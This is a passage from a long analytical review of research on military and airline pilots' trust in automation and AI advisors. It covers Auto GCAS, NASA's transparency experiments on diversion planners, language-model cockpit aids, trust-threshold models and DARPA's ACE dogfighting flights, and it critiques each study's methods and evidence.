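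Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers the same question, and 80% chose that level for themselves. When the engineers guessed what pilots would say, it was again the most common answer, at 46%. Niedober and colleagues take this as a sign that the designers understood their users. But the engineers' guesses were quite spread out, and they knew these particular pilots well.

Pilots and engineers also plotted their trust against the system's capability on a graph, where a diagonal line represented trust that matched capability. The 11 pilots who completed the graph generally began below the line and rose to just under it as they gained experience. The engineers showed a similar pattern. Both groups described a "healthy skepticism", which the test pilots called an integral part of their training. Niedober and colleagues trace the engineers' skepticism to their sense of responsibility for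 the pilots' lives and their contact with test pilots.

The graph is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it looks. The pilots rated both their own trust and the system's capability, so the graph shows capability only as they perceived it. A pilot who badly overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still land exactly on the line. The pilots also marked their starting point from memory, after they had come to like the system.

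Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped to develop and test Auto GCAS may have been biased in its favour. They also found things that lowered trust or might lower it later. Some people said the system had failed in a crash, but the aircraft did not have it. Others believed they had flown with it but had used another system with a similar name. Several pilots thought Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it themselves, so they might approve of it in a survey and still switch it off.

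### Flying lower because of the safety system

Auto GCAS protects pilots best if they fly as they did before they had it. Three of the 15 test pilots said it would change how they flew, and one admitted it had made him more comfortable flying lower.

The chevrons make this easier because a pilot can use them to judge how much room is left. Pilots disagreed about whether to include them in the version for squadrons. Developmental test pilots, who check whether a system works as designed, typically wanted them off by default, while operational test pilots, who check whether it is useful to a fighting unit, typically wanted them on. Supporters pointed out that the chevrons give a pilot the chance to pull up before the system does.

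So a display that helps pilots predict the system may also encourage them to depend on it too much. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment comparing the altitudes of pilots who have the chevrons with those of pilots who don't. That would be a good test because it would measure reliance directly. Three pilots' remarks cannot show how common the habit is or whether it takes away much of the benefit.

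### From test pilots to squadrons

Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed answers that 142 operational F-16 pilots gave shortly after they received Auto GCAS, without having spent years watching it succeed. The model predicts that people will use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use, and Richardson found support for a version adapted to Auto GCAS. The model fits a little awkwardly because pilots have almost nothing to operate once the system is on, so "use" mostly means not turning it off.

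In a survey of 142 operational pilots from about the same time, only about 12% said the system had ever activated for them. Most therefore formed their opinions from briefings, other people's stories, and their own flights in which it never activated. A long run of such flights shows that the system does not interfere, which is what pilots cared about most, but provides no evidence that it would save them.

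Some of the activations behind the 12% figure may have been nuisances. The figure comes to about 17 pilots, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine put the number of pilots saved at four in the summer of 2016. Unless the difference is due to the dates of the two counts, most of the activations were not officially saves. Some pilots may have triggered the system deliberately, and others might have recovered without help. Only a breakdown of the 17 cases could show how many were nuisance activations.

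The Air Force also funded a study that was to follow operational pilots for four years. It aimed to record users' concerns and experience as they emerged, starting with visits to squadrons (Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*). After the first year, Ho, Sadler and colleagues reported from interviews with F-16 pilots that the system was generally well received and that pilots trusted it appropriately (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017).

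Known saves and generally reliable performance raised pilots' trust. Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware and not on the system, which kept their trust from falling. If the software was actually at fault, this habit would leave them trusting the system too much, and interviews alone cannot establish which was at fault. To the researchers' surprise, pilots said that activations did not damage reputations. Some people in the profession had thought that these crashes weeded out the weak, so pilots might have been ashamed of needing a rescue, which would have given them a reason to turn the system off. The chevrons also came up again in the interviews, as something that could change how pilots fly in service.

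Pilots had learned to ignore or turn off the older warnings, and their distrust might have carried over to Auto GCAS. Its acceptance suggests that any such distrust did no lasting harm, though nobody measured the effect separately. Lyons later worked on a study of fighter pilots working with reliable and unreliable drones. He told PsyPost (*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*) that a bad experience with one technology had not made the pilots think worse of similar ones, but added that a single study needs replication. The rumours about Auto GCAS are a different problem, because people blamed the system for another aircraft's accident.

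The off switch keeps the pilot nominally in command, which probably made the system easier to accept, but it is not among the four factors that Lyons and colleagues say shaped the test pilots' trust. Defence Blog also mentions an override, though 1.5 seconds leaves little chance to use it. As with automatic chaff and flares, the pilot's real choice is whether to have the system on beforehand.

### Saves and losses

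The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, up from the company's May 2020 count of nine aircraft and 10 pilots. The F-35 received the system in 2019. F-16s were still using it in March 2026, when Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed technicians maintaining it in New Mexico.

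The number of saves doesn't show how often the system fails. To measure that, the Air Force would also have to count the equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, including any whose pilots had switched the system off. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Koltai and colleagues more cautiously describe it as designed to prevent up to 98% of past accidents. An estimate based on past accidents assumes that pilots will keep flying as they did before, but some may not, like the pilot who flew lower.

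The design also makes some aircraft losses likely. The system depends on satellite navigation and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, so a wrong position or an out-of-date map can make it fail. It cannot pull up an aircraft that is too slow or too badly damaged to climb. Older F-16s did not have the system because their analogue flight-control computers could not run it. Air Force Reserve Command describes flight tests of digital cards to fix this.

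### How much a narrow system can show about an associate

Pilots let Auto GCAS take the controls partly because they always share its goal of avoiding the ground, and whether the aircraft is about to hit it usually has a single right answer. The fuel calculations that the Mission Management Aid's aircrew readily gave up were similar in this respect. With re-routing, a pilot may disagree with the machine even when it is working perfectly. Auto GCAS also does not have to infer what the pilot is trying to do, as an associate does.

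The ground-collision system also acts far less often than an AI associate would. It made nine saves between late 2014 and May 2020, on a fleet that had grown to more than 600 equipped F-16s, or roughly one a year for every 400 aircraft. Almost no pilot will ever need the system, so pilots' trust in it depends mostly on its reputation. An associate that stepped in 30 times a flight, and was wrong to do so only 2% of the time, would annoy its crew about six times in every 10 flights. Its pilots would soon have direct experience of it, which is a better basis for calibrated trust, but they would also have many more occasions to turn it off.

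The method of setting the nuisance budget should transfer better than the trust ratings. Designers could record when crews start a task by hand and have the associate wait until then. This might work well for a checklist or a fuel transfer. It would be harder for re-routing around a missile site, because crews would start at different times depending on their plan, fuel and workload. The 1.5-second limit was convenient because it fitted all conditions once the engineers allowed for what the aircraft could do.

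Adding even one more narrow system can create a new hazard. A companion to Auto GCAS takes control to avoid collisions between aircraft, but on its own it has no information about the ground, so it could steer a fighter away from another aircraft and toward a hillside. The Air Force has had to develop and test a third system that combines the two. An associate with authority over routes, weapons and defences would need the same kind of coordination among many more functions, with far less agreement about which should take priority.

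## Explaining advice to pilots

Auto GCAS leaves no time for an explanation, and pilots hardly need one. When an associate recommends a diversion airport or a new route, the pilot may have a few minutes to weigh the advice and may want to know the reasons for it. In human factors research, transparency means how much a system shows of its data, reasoning, confidence and plans. Most of the field's experiments with pilots test whether transparency raises trust. Few test the harder question of whether it helps pilots tell good advice from bad.

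### The option, its chances and the reasons

An associate can show a recommendation alone, such as an airport and a runway, or add an estimate of how likely the landing is to succeed, or add both that estimate and the reasons for it. NASA compared these three displays in two experiments.

They correspond roughly to the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model draws on Mica Endsley's account of how people follow a changing situation, in which they perceive its elements, work out what these mean together, and project what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes three matching levels of information that a machine should show. Level 1 is its current state, goals and plans, level 2 is its reasoning and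 the constraints on it, and level 3 is its predictions, with their uncertainty.

| What the pilot sees | Example from the NASA displays | Chen's level |
|---|---|---|
| The option alone | Airport, runway and its length, type of approach, distance | 1 |
| Its chance of success | A 55% chance of completing the approach and landing | 3 |
| The reasons | The crosswind on the runway is too high for a safe landing | 2 |

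Chen's levels are independent, unlike Endsley's stages, which build on one another. The level numbers are therefore not a ranking, and a display can show a prediction (level 3) without the reasoning (level 2). NASA added level 3 before level 2, so neither experiment shows how reasons would affect pilots without a percentage beside them.

Pilots also need to know that the percentage is the chance of landing at the first attempt, so 55% means a 45% chance of having to break off the approach and try again or go elsewhere. A pilot who misread this as a 45% chance of crashing would reject a usable runway. The researchers covered this in training.

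### Choosing a runway from slides

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends where to land a damaged aircraft. It estimates the risks of the flight to each airport, the approach and the runway, and combines them into an overall chance of success. In an early simulator experiment, many pilots preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and winds, and those who chose badly for this reason tended to crash. This result suggested that the display should make the risk more obvious.

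Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, tried this with 12 commercial pilots, each with more than 5,000 hours. The pilots worked through six diversions around Denver on PowerPoint slides, two with each display, with no time limit. For each diversion, they saw five possible landings in random order, rated the safety of each, and ranked them from best to worst.

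Pilots' trust, scored from 7 to 49 on a questionnaire, was lowest when the display showed only the option and highest when it gave the reasons. Only these two displays differed reliably. Two of the items whose scores rose were about being comfortable relying on the planner in future and wanting it for a very hard task, so the scale partly measured acceptance. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons. In a related NASA simulation reported by Dao (2015), pilots also found a recommender effective but wanted better explanations.

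Trusting a planner differs from agreeing with its advice, because a pilot can trust it in general and still choose another runway. The pilots' safety ratings matched the planner's more closely when they saw its reasons. However, some pilots may have copied the planner's rating, which the display showed on the same five-step scale they had to use. Agreement was still poor, at less than 0.4 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some pilots judged safety by whether they themselves could fly the approach, and as a group the pilots were less cautious than the planner.

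### Six aircraft at once

In 2016, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment, reported in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. They used the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which contains the earlier planner's software and which NASA was developing for ground staff who would support airliners with smaller crews. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with over 10,000 flight hours, played the ground operator. Each pilot had six scenarios, with six aircraft to divert under time pressure in each, for a total of 36 decisions.

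The best available landing had an 80% to 100% chance of success for half the aircraft and a 40% to 65% chance for the others. The computer logged whether pilots checked the weather broadcast or approach chart behind a recommendation, whether they looked at other airports, and whether they accepted the recommended runway.

Trust was again highest with the reasons and lowest without any explanation. Pilots also checked less. With the option alone they looked up the weather or the chart for 62% to 65% of aircraft, and with the other two displays for 28% to 44%. Their search for other airports depended on how good the planner's best option was:

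| Share of aircraft for which pilots looked at other airports | Option alone | With the chance of success | With the reasons as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best landing likely to succeed | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Best landing risky | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The percentage accounts for nearly all of the change. Adding the reasons did not significantly change checking or searching any further, although trust ratings were highest when the reasons were included. The reasons may therefore have improved pilots' opinion of the planner without changing how they used it.

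Pilots seemed to believe the planner's estimate of a risky landing, but not that it had found the best landing available. Sadler and colleagues could not explain this. One pilot gave a clue in an interview afterwards, when he proposed a method of choosing that was effectively the one the planner already used. He had learned from the reasons on the screen what was wrong with a runway, but evidently not how the planner had compared it with the others. A short list of the next-best runways, with their lower chances of success, might have satisfied him sooner than more detail about the planner's first choice.

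Pilots accepted the recommended runway in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the condition. Sadler and colleagues state in their abstract that agreement rose with transparency, but their statistical test found no significant effect. With only 12 pilots and agreement this high, the study could hardly have detected a modest effect. Pilots accepted risky recommendations less often than safe ones. Some of their refusals may have been sensible, since several said they consider whether an airport has services for their airline, which the planner's calculation left out.

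*Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) examined the trust ratings from the same experiment more closely, so it is not an independent confirmation. Pilots gave the bare recommendation lower ratings if they had already seen the percentages or the reasons. Part of the gain in trust may therefore come from comparison, since every pilot in both NASA experiments saw all three displays. An airline crew would normally have only one, and might not trust a bare recommendation less for lacking information the crew had never seen.

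### Eighteen Airbus pilots

Ternus (2024) avoided this problem by giving each pilot only one version. Her master's thesis, *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, concerns a system that the German Aerospace Center is developing as a research platform. The system monitors the route and the destination, sends the crew messages with recommendations, and rates nearby airports. The AI for this use did not yet exist, so Ternus wrote the messages herself, with advice from two pilots and an engineer.

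Eighteen professional pilots used the system in an A320 simulator with flat panels in place of real instruments. They flew parts of two flights to Munich. On one, the crosswind there rose above the company's limit, and on the other, snow threatened to close both runways. Nine pilots could open extra pages showing each message's data source and confidence level, and the factors behind each airport's rating. The other nine saw only the messages and the overall ratings.

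Pilots who received explanations did not rate the system as significantly more trustworthy. On a general trust scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 3.37 after the first flight and 3.43 after the second, while pilots without explanations averaged 3.24 and 3.26. Scores on two further scales, one from air traffic management and one built on EASA's guidance, also did not differ reliably.

The exception was a question about whether pilots had enough information to trust the system adequately. After the second flight, pilots with explanations rated this 3.78 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for those without. The gap after the first flight was smaller and not reliable. At least two pilots forgot they could open the message pages until someone reminded them for the second flight, which may explain the change. But Ternus asked many questions, so one reliable difference among them could be due to chance.

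If the difference is real, explanations gave pilots better grounds for their trust without raising it much. That would be good for calibration, but the study cannot confirm it, because it measured only pilots' own reports and its scenarios did not test whether they would catch bad advice. Nine pilots in each group are also too few to rule out a moderate rise in trust.

In the interviews, pilots said the explanations helped them trust the system. They valued the data source most, and four of the nine pilots without the extra pages asked for a data source unprompted. They were less sure about the confidence level, and several said they could judge it only after using the system for a long time.

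### When the advice is wrong

An explanation that only raises trust is of little use for calibration, because trust should fall when the advice is poor. Sadler's experiment could not test whether it did, because the planner always recommended the landing it calculated to be best. The slide experiment tested this in a limited way. In three of its six scenarios, the pilots knew about a problem that the planner had no data on: a sick passenger, a shattered windshield, or a failure of the air conditioning that keeps the cabin pressurised. The safest runway was then not necessarily the best one, because the crew might need a hospital or a repair shop.

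The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings of the five landings followed the planner's. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| | Option alone | With the chance of success | With the reasons as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had all the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Pilots followed the planner much less when it lacked a fact, so they were not accepting its advice blindly. But the last figure in the bottom row was the highest of the three, and it should have been low if the reasons had helped pilots see the planner's limits. The differences along that row were not statistically significant. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing, or that the mix of scenarios may have caused the increase. No one independently established which landing was best, and the "expert"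 ranking used as a comparison pooled the choices of the same 12 pilots.

Explanations probably expose some kinds of error better than others. The planner's reasons covered the route, the approach and the runway, and they could all be true while the advice was still wrong for a sick passenger. To see the problem, a pilot had to notice something missing from the list. An error in the reasons is easier to catch. If an associate recommends a detour to avoid a missile site, and the crew have just heard on the radio that the site is destroyed, they can see the mistake at once from the stated reason. Chen's model relies on this sort of case, in which the human has information that the machine lacks and tells it to drop a constraint.

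Specialists can sometimes spot omissions too. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes controllers judging two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, that issued instructions to aircraft. The display showed which aircraft each agent had treated as relevant. Controllers checked whether these were the right aircraft and whether the plan suited them. They often found that the agents fell short of good controlling, and adjusted their trust accordingly. Controllers pick out relevant traffic all day, so they notice when an aircraft is missing. A pilot has less practice at noticing gaps in a planner's list of risk factors.

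How often pilots agree with advice does not show whether explanations help. Suppose a planner is right in 80 of 100 diversions, and a pilot who rejects a wrong recommendation always finds a good runway. Without explanations, pilots accept 64 of the right recommendations and 6 of the wrong ones, and make 78 good decisions. With explanations, they accept 74 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, so agreement rises from 70% to 90%, but they still make 78 good decisions.

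*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators, uses a better method. It records each operator's decision before and after they see the AI's advice, then measures how often operators rightly switch to the AI's answer and how often they rightly keep their own. If they rightly keep their own answers less often, the interface may be leading them to abandon correct judgements. The NASA experiments could have used this method by asking pilots to pick a runway before showing them the planner's choice.

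### Reading time and clutter

Reasons take longer to read than a percentage. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read. That is a quarter of the minute that a fast jet's crew would have after learning of a missile site 20 kilometres ahead. Sadler and colleagues note that under time pressure a pilot may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, and that reasons could do harm by delaying the decision. In the slide experiment, pilots reported the lowest workload when shown the percentage without reasons, although the difference was not reliable.

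Studies of people supervising machines give mixed results on whether explanations slow decisions or add to workload. According to the 2018 paper on Chen's model, one experiment found that showing a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty improved trust and target identification but slowed decisions and raised workload. Another, with a planning agent, found better performance at no extra workload. In a third, people monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers. They trusted it most when its display showed its plans, reasoning and predictions, and adding its uncertainty brought no further benefit. Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the model, report that transparency consistently improved task performance in their own simulations. Participants in these studies did not have to fly an aircraft while reading the information.

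The simplest way to avoid clutter is to put explanations behind a button, as Ternus did, but pilots may then forget about them, as some in her study did. Two of those who read the text found that it demanded too much attention, while others thought the amount was necessary. Some also found the page of airport details cluttered. The most common request from NASA's pilots was for fewer menus between them and the weather reports and approach charts they needed to check a recommendation. Showing that evidence automatically might calibrate pilots' trust better than a longer explanation, because it makes recommendations easier to check.

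### Explanations that persuade without being right

The NASA planner's reasons came from the same risk figures as its recommendation. Several groups now want to put language models in the cockpit, but a language model can write a fluent reason that isn't based on any such figures. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects a language model to a flight simulator to give pilots recommendations in real time, leaving the decision to them. Its developers present their initial evaluation with professional pilots as an early step towards learning whether such models are suitable for the cockpit.

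The advice itself is not yet dependable. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and judged them against the handbooks for particular aircraft. The agents left out steps when they repeated a task, and sometimes departed from the handbook because their general knowledge of flying did not match the aircraft's requirements. The second error would be hard to catch from an explanation, because the reason given could be sound for most aircraft and an experienced pilot might accept it as good practice.

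*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments outside aviation in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic, and so relied too much on the advice. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the theory that a doubtful person will read them critically and stop rejecting good advice. This would be risky in a cockpit. A pilot may distrust a recommendation because it is wrong, and a persuasive explanation could lead the pilot to accept it when the pilot's own judgement is the last protection against the error.

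## How trust changes with flying experience

Pilots reassess an AI crewmember on every flight, and may give it a task and take the task back a minute later. A questionnaire filled in after landing averages over these changes. Researchers have looked for the changes in a small Canadian aeroplane, in jet trainers with cockpit sensors, and in simulators where a fighter pilot directs uncrewed aircraft.

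### Trust and the level the moment demands

In the threshold account, the threshold is the level of trust the situation requires. The pilot leaves the system on while their trust in it is above the threshold and takes over when it falls below. A takeover can follow a clumsy turn, which lowers trust, or a gust near the runway, which raises the threshold even if the system is flying as well as before.

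Ming Hou of Canada's defence research agency developed a related model called IMPACTS homeostasis. IMPACTS stands for seven things he thinks an AI system needs to earn trust: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. Homeostasis is the way a body keeps its temperature steady, and *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* (Hou, 2024) describes software that would regulate trust in a similar way. The software would start with an estimate of the operator's trust, set before the operation, and adjust it when the system's behaviour departed from what the operator expected. It would also estimate how much trust the system deserves, partly from the system's assessment of itself. If the operator's trust were too far above or below that level, the software would act. For example, a robot that arrived late might apologise, explain that it had lost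 its satellite signal, and suggest that the operator steer it until the signal returned.

Hou's software compares a pilot's trust with how much trust the system deserves. Whether the pilot takes over depends instead on how much trust the situation demands, so a pilot whose trust is well above that threshold may still trust the system far too much. Only Hou's comparison would reveal this. The software is still a design. According to Hou, a large military exercise validated the seven requirements, but the trust-management software has yet to go through simulator evaluations and field trials. It also relies on the system's self-assessment, which is a weakness because a learned controller in unfamiliar conditions may rate itself highly when it is wrong.

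*Active trust management for successful human robot teaming* takes a similar view to the threshold account, in which trust has to be sufficient for the task. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) offers a useful starting point for deciding what is sufficient. Glenn Taylor worked for SoarTech, an American firm that studied pilots' trust for DARPA, and is not the British researcher behind PACT. Following earlier work by Okamura and Yamada, he compares the pilot's chance of succeeding at a task, the system's chance, and the pilot's estimate of the system's chance. Pilots over-trust a system if they think it is better than they are when it is worse, and under-trust it if they think it is worse when it is better.

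By this definition, the pilot's own ability is the threshold, so a large misjudgement of the system can be harmless. Suppose a pilot would win 50 of 100 practice fights and the system would win 90. If the pilot thinks the system would win only 60, the pilot greatly underestimates it but is still right to leave it on.

The definition omits the pilot's ability to watch the system and correct its errors. Suppose a pilot flying by hand makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 manoeuvres. The system is equally safe if the errors the pilot fails to catch are just as rare. The table uses invented figures to show how this changes during a flight.

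| Situation | System errors the pilot catches in time | Highest error rate at which the system is as safe as the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, far above the ground | 99 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Just after lift-off | 1 in 2 | 1 in 500 |
| Last seconds before touchdown | 1 in 5 | 1 in 800 |

A sensible pilot would therefore require the same system to be far more reliable near the ground, even though the pilot's own error rate also varies between phases of flight. The pilot can accept a less reliable system in cruise only while monitoring it. If other work reduced the share of errors the pilot catches from 99% to 50%, the system would have to make one-fiftieth as many errors to be as safe.

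### The threshold in a light aircraft

Wang and colleagues applied the threshold account to Ribbit's optionally piloted aircraft, which can fly with or without a pilot aboard. Hou, who developed the model, is a co-author and so helped to judge how well it fitted. A pilot aboard could disengage the system at any time, and crew on the ground could monitor the flight or take control. The tests included summer and winter flights, with crosswinds up to the maximum demonstrated for the aircraft.

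Taxiing was slow and simple, and the crew set a very low threshold for the trust they needed to leave the system in control. Wang and colleagues explain the test pilot's takeovers by his impatience with the system's gentle driving, which sometimes raised that threshold above his trust. The engineers watching the same run saw a system working as they had designed it, so crew members can judge the same behaviour differently.

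The threshold climbed steadily during the take-off roll. The crew had to monitor the speed, the runway centreline, the engine, the remaining distance, the radio and any debris that might force them to stop. Wind added to the uncertainty. The rising threshold would explain why a hand hovers over the disengage switch in the cockpit video. The threshold fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure.

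Trust grew slowly in cruise. On landing, the threshold rose faster than on take-off and reached its highest point of the flight. The crew wanted a precise and stable approach because losing energy is generally harder to manage than adding it with the engine. The engine is also at idle in the last moments, which leaves fewer ways to correct a mistake. Once the aircraft had left the runway, trust and the threshold returned to their taxiing levels.

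One set of test flights fits this pattern less well. The team moved the aircraft's controls back and forth at increasing frequency to measure how it responded. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they made them by hand than when the system did, even though they knew the system could control the aircraft more finely and, with proper planning, keep it within safe limits. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reduced sense of control and the physical stress of the motion lowered trust. Unpredictability may also have contributed, because a pilot who isn't making the movements doesn't know what is coming next.

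The evidence for all these curves is weak, because the five crew members scored both trust and thresholds afterwards from the recordings. They relied partly on the number and timing of disengagements and on the pilot's body language. The curves cannot show that low trust leads to disengagement, because the disengagements helped determine the trust scores.

The taxiing example also shows why the account is hard to test. If impatience can raise the threshold, so can boredom, curiosity or a wish to practise, and the account will then fit any takeover after the fact. A fair test would need a measure of the threshold that doesn't depend on whether the pilot took over. Pilots could say before each phase what error rate they would accept, and report their trust at intervals during it. Researchers could then check whether the gap between the two predicted the next takeover. This would be easiest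 in a simulator, where every pilot could face the same gust at the same height.

### A programme to build trust in dogfights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) began in 2019. DARPA's *ACE* lists among the programme's aims methods to measure, calibrate, increase and predict human trust in combat autonomy. The pilot would choose targets and the overall strategy while the aircraft flew the fight. Group Captain Miller had wanted the computer to fly so that the pilot could fight, but ACE would also give the computer part of the fighting.

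The programme started with dogfights, close-range fights between aircraft that can see each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by one of the teams in the 2020 contest, explains that pilots must master the basic manoeuvres of such fights before moving on to harder missions. An AI would earn trust in the same order. The contest, which Heron Systems won in simulators, tested skill more than trust, because the human pilot flew against the AI and never had to depend on it.

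SoarTech led the first phase of one trust research project, with Collins Aerospace, the University of Iowa and Raytheon. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), a trade report of SoarTech's own account, the company modelled pilots' trust from their use of the system and from physiological data. It left comparing that trust with the system's real capability for a later step.

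SoarTech also used a virtual-reality cockpit to try displays that might calibrate trust. Taylor describes three cues in the pilot's headset. One showed whether the autonomy classified the aircraft as attacking, neutral or defending. Another gave the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, which separate software estimated from past performance in similar situations. The third showed the direction and force of the next manoeuvre some seconds before it happened, accompanied by tones.

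Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor thought it had to be reliable to be useful. The manoeuvre cue was not fully working during the evaluation, but a working version might have eased the discomfort Ribbit's pilots felt when somebody else moved the controls.

The autonomy also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow. A slower display is easier to read, but it may lag behind the decision the aircraft is already carrying out. Taylor also notes that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the system, so a company selling autonomy may be reluctant to build one.

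### Trust measured in flight

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that Air Force test pilots made numerous flights in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. It reports that these responses gave researchers clues about whether a pilot trusted the AI, but includes no results.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports on nine pilots who each had a mission-management task while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft through dogfights, across nine live-flight scenarios. The researchers used three indicators of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload. They compared these with conventional trust questionnaires and concluded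 that the indicators could measure trust in real time.

This improves on the Ribbit study because the measurements came from the flights themselves. The setting also resembles the job planned under ACE, with a pilot who cannot watch the autonomy all the time. But Highland and colleagues had not yet sorted the trust they measured into justified trust, over-trust and under-trust.

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory studied 17 active-duty military aviators who did several aviation-like tasks at once on a simulator. It found a gap between their beliefs and their behaviour, and concluded that what aviators say about their trust is not enough to predict how they use automation. If that holds in a dogfight, a trust indicator that matches questionnaire answers may still be poor at predicting when a pilot will take over.

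ACE also helped to fund *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a test of an aid meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and other combat tasks. Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres with and without the aid while the researchers recorded gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust. Performance and trust were higher with the aid, and workload was lower.

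The higher trust is hard to interpret because the autonomous agents were only simulated to be in control, so pilots' trust couldn't be compared with how well the agents flew. The performance result is more useful. If pilots did their other tasks better because they checked the autonomy at the right moments, the aid could be valuable even if their trust stayed the same. Testing whether pilots also catch more of the agents' mistakes would require an experiment in which the agents make mistakes.

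### What officials reported about the X-62A

In December 2022, ACE teams put their software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 also known as VISTA. Over several days, four organisations flew different AI agents on it against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, saving a year or more. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but some differences between the flights and the simulations.

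Dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that, during the dogfights, safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI.

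This is weaker evidence of trust in the AI than it sounds. If 1,200 miles an hour was the closing speed, the aircraft were little more than a second apart at their nearest. A safety pilot would have had to decide earlier whether to take over, based on the planned separation and the software's safety limits. The safety pilots may have trusted those limits and the test team much more than the AI's judgement. Kohler also gives the number of test flights (21) but not the number of dogfights. Even 30 dogfights without a takeover would be compatible with a true takeover rate of nearly one in ten.

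The system also changed as the pilots gained experience with it. Over the 21 flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. According to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, the team sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. The pilots' trust in one version may not have been justified for the next, although some changes presumably fixed problems they had seen.

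Officials withheld the AI's win-loss record, citing national security. Hefron argued that asking who won would miss the nuance of the testing. That is fair for a safety test, but pilots deciding whether to leave a fight to the AI need to know how often it wins. Colonel James Valpiani, head of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that there was no route to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

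The trust evidence from ACE comes mainly from the instrumented flights and the simulators. DARPA had announced trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later in 2023, but Kohler and Breaking Defense report only statements about safety and confidence. Valpiani, an official, said the AI agents had performed well in general, but his judgement gives little indication of how much the pilots trusted them or why.

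### Directing aircraft from another cockpit

The threshold account applies differently to uncrewed wingmen, because the pilot is in a different aircraft. The US Air Force calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft and intends them to fly with fighters such as the F-22. They are not strictly associates, since they are not aboard, but pilots face much the same decision about what to delegate. A pilot who loses trust in a wingman cannot take over its controls and has to send it more detailed orders, which leaves less attention for everything else.

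PsyPost reports that experienced fighter pilots in the drone study Lyons worked on could tell the reliable aircraft from the unreliable ones. Without that ability, a pilot might trust all of their wingmen less because one was unreliable.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, measured trust during missions, not only at the end. Fourteen military pilots, with about 1,600 flight hours on average, and 14 people with little or no flying experience used an F-16 simulator. They used a tablet in the cockpit to control four wingmen, which searched for enemy air defences. The wingmen combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, some of which were decoys. Participants had to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. After each decision, a message told them whether they had been right.

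Participants flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet as often as they liked, and the rating box blinked after 45 seconds to remind them. The researchers varied the accuracy of the scores. Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the scores were accurate or initially accurate, and 2.37 in the two where they were inaccurate or initially inaccurate. Participants also followed the recommendations more and identified targets better in the two missions with higher trust.

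Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust within a mission, and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly alter it. They also think trust reset with each new mission. This would matter for training, since it suggests that one bad sortie need not damage trust in the next.

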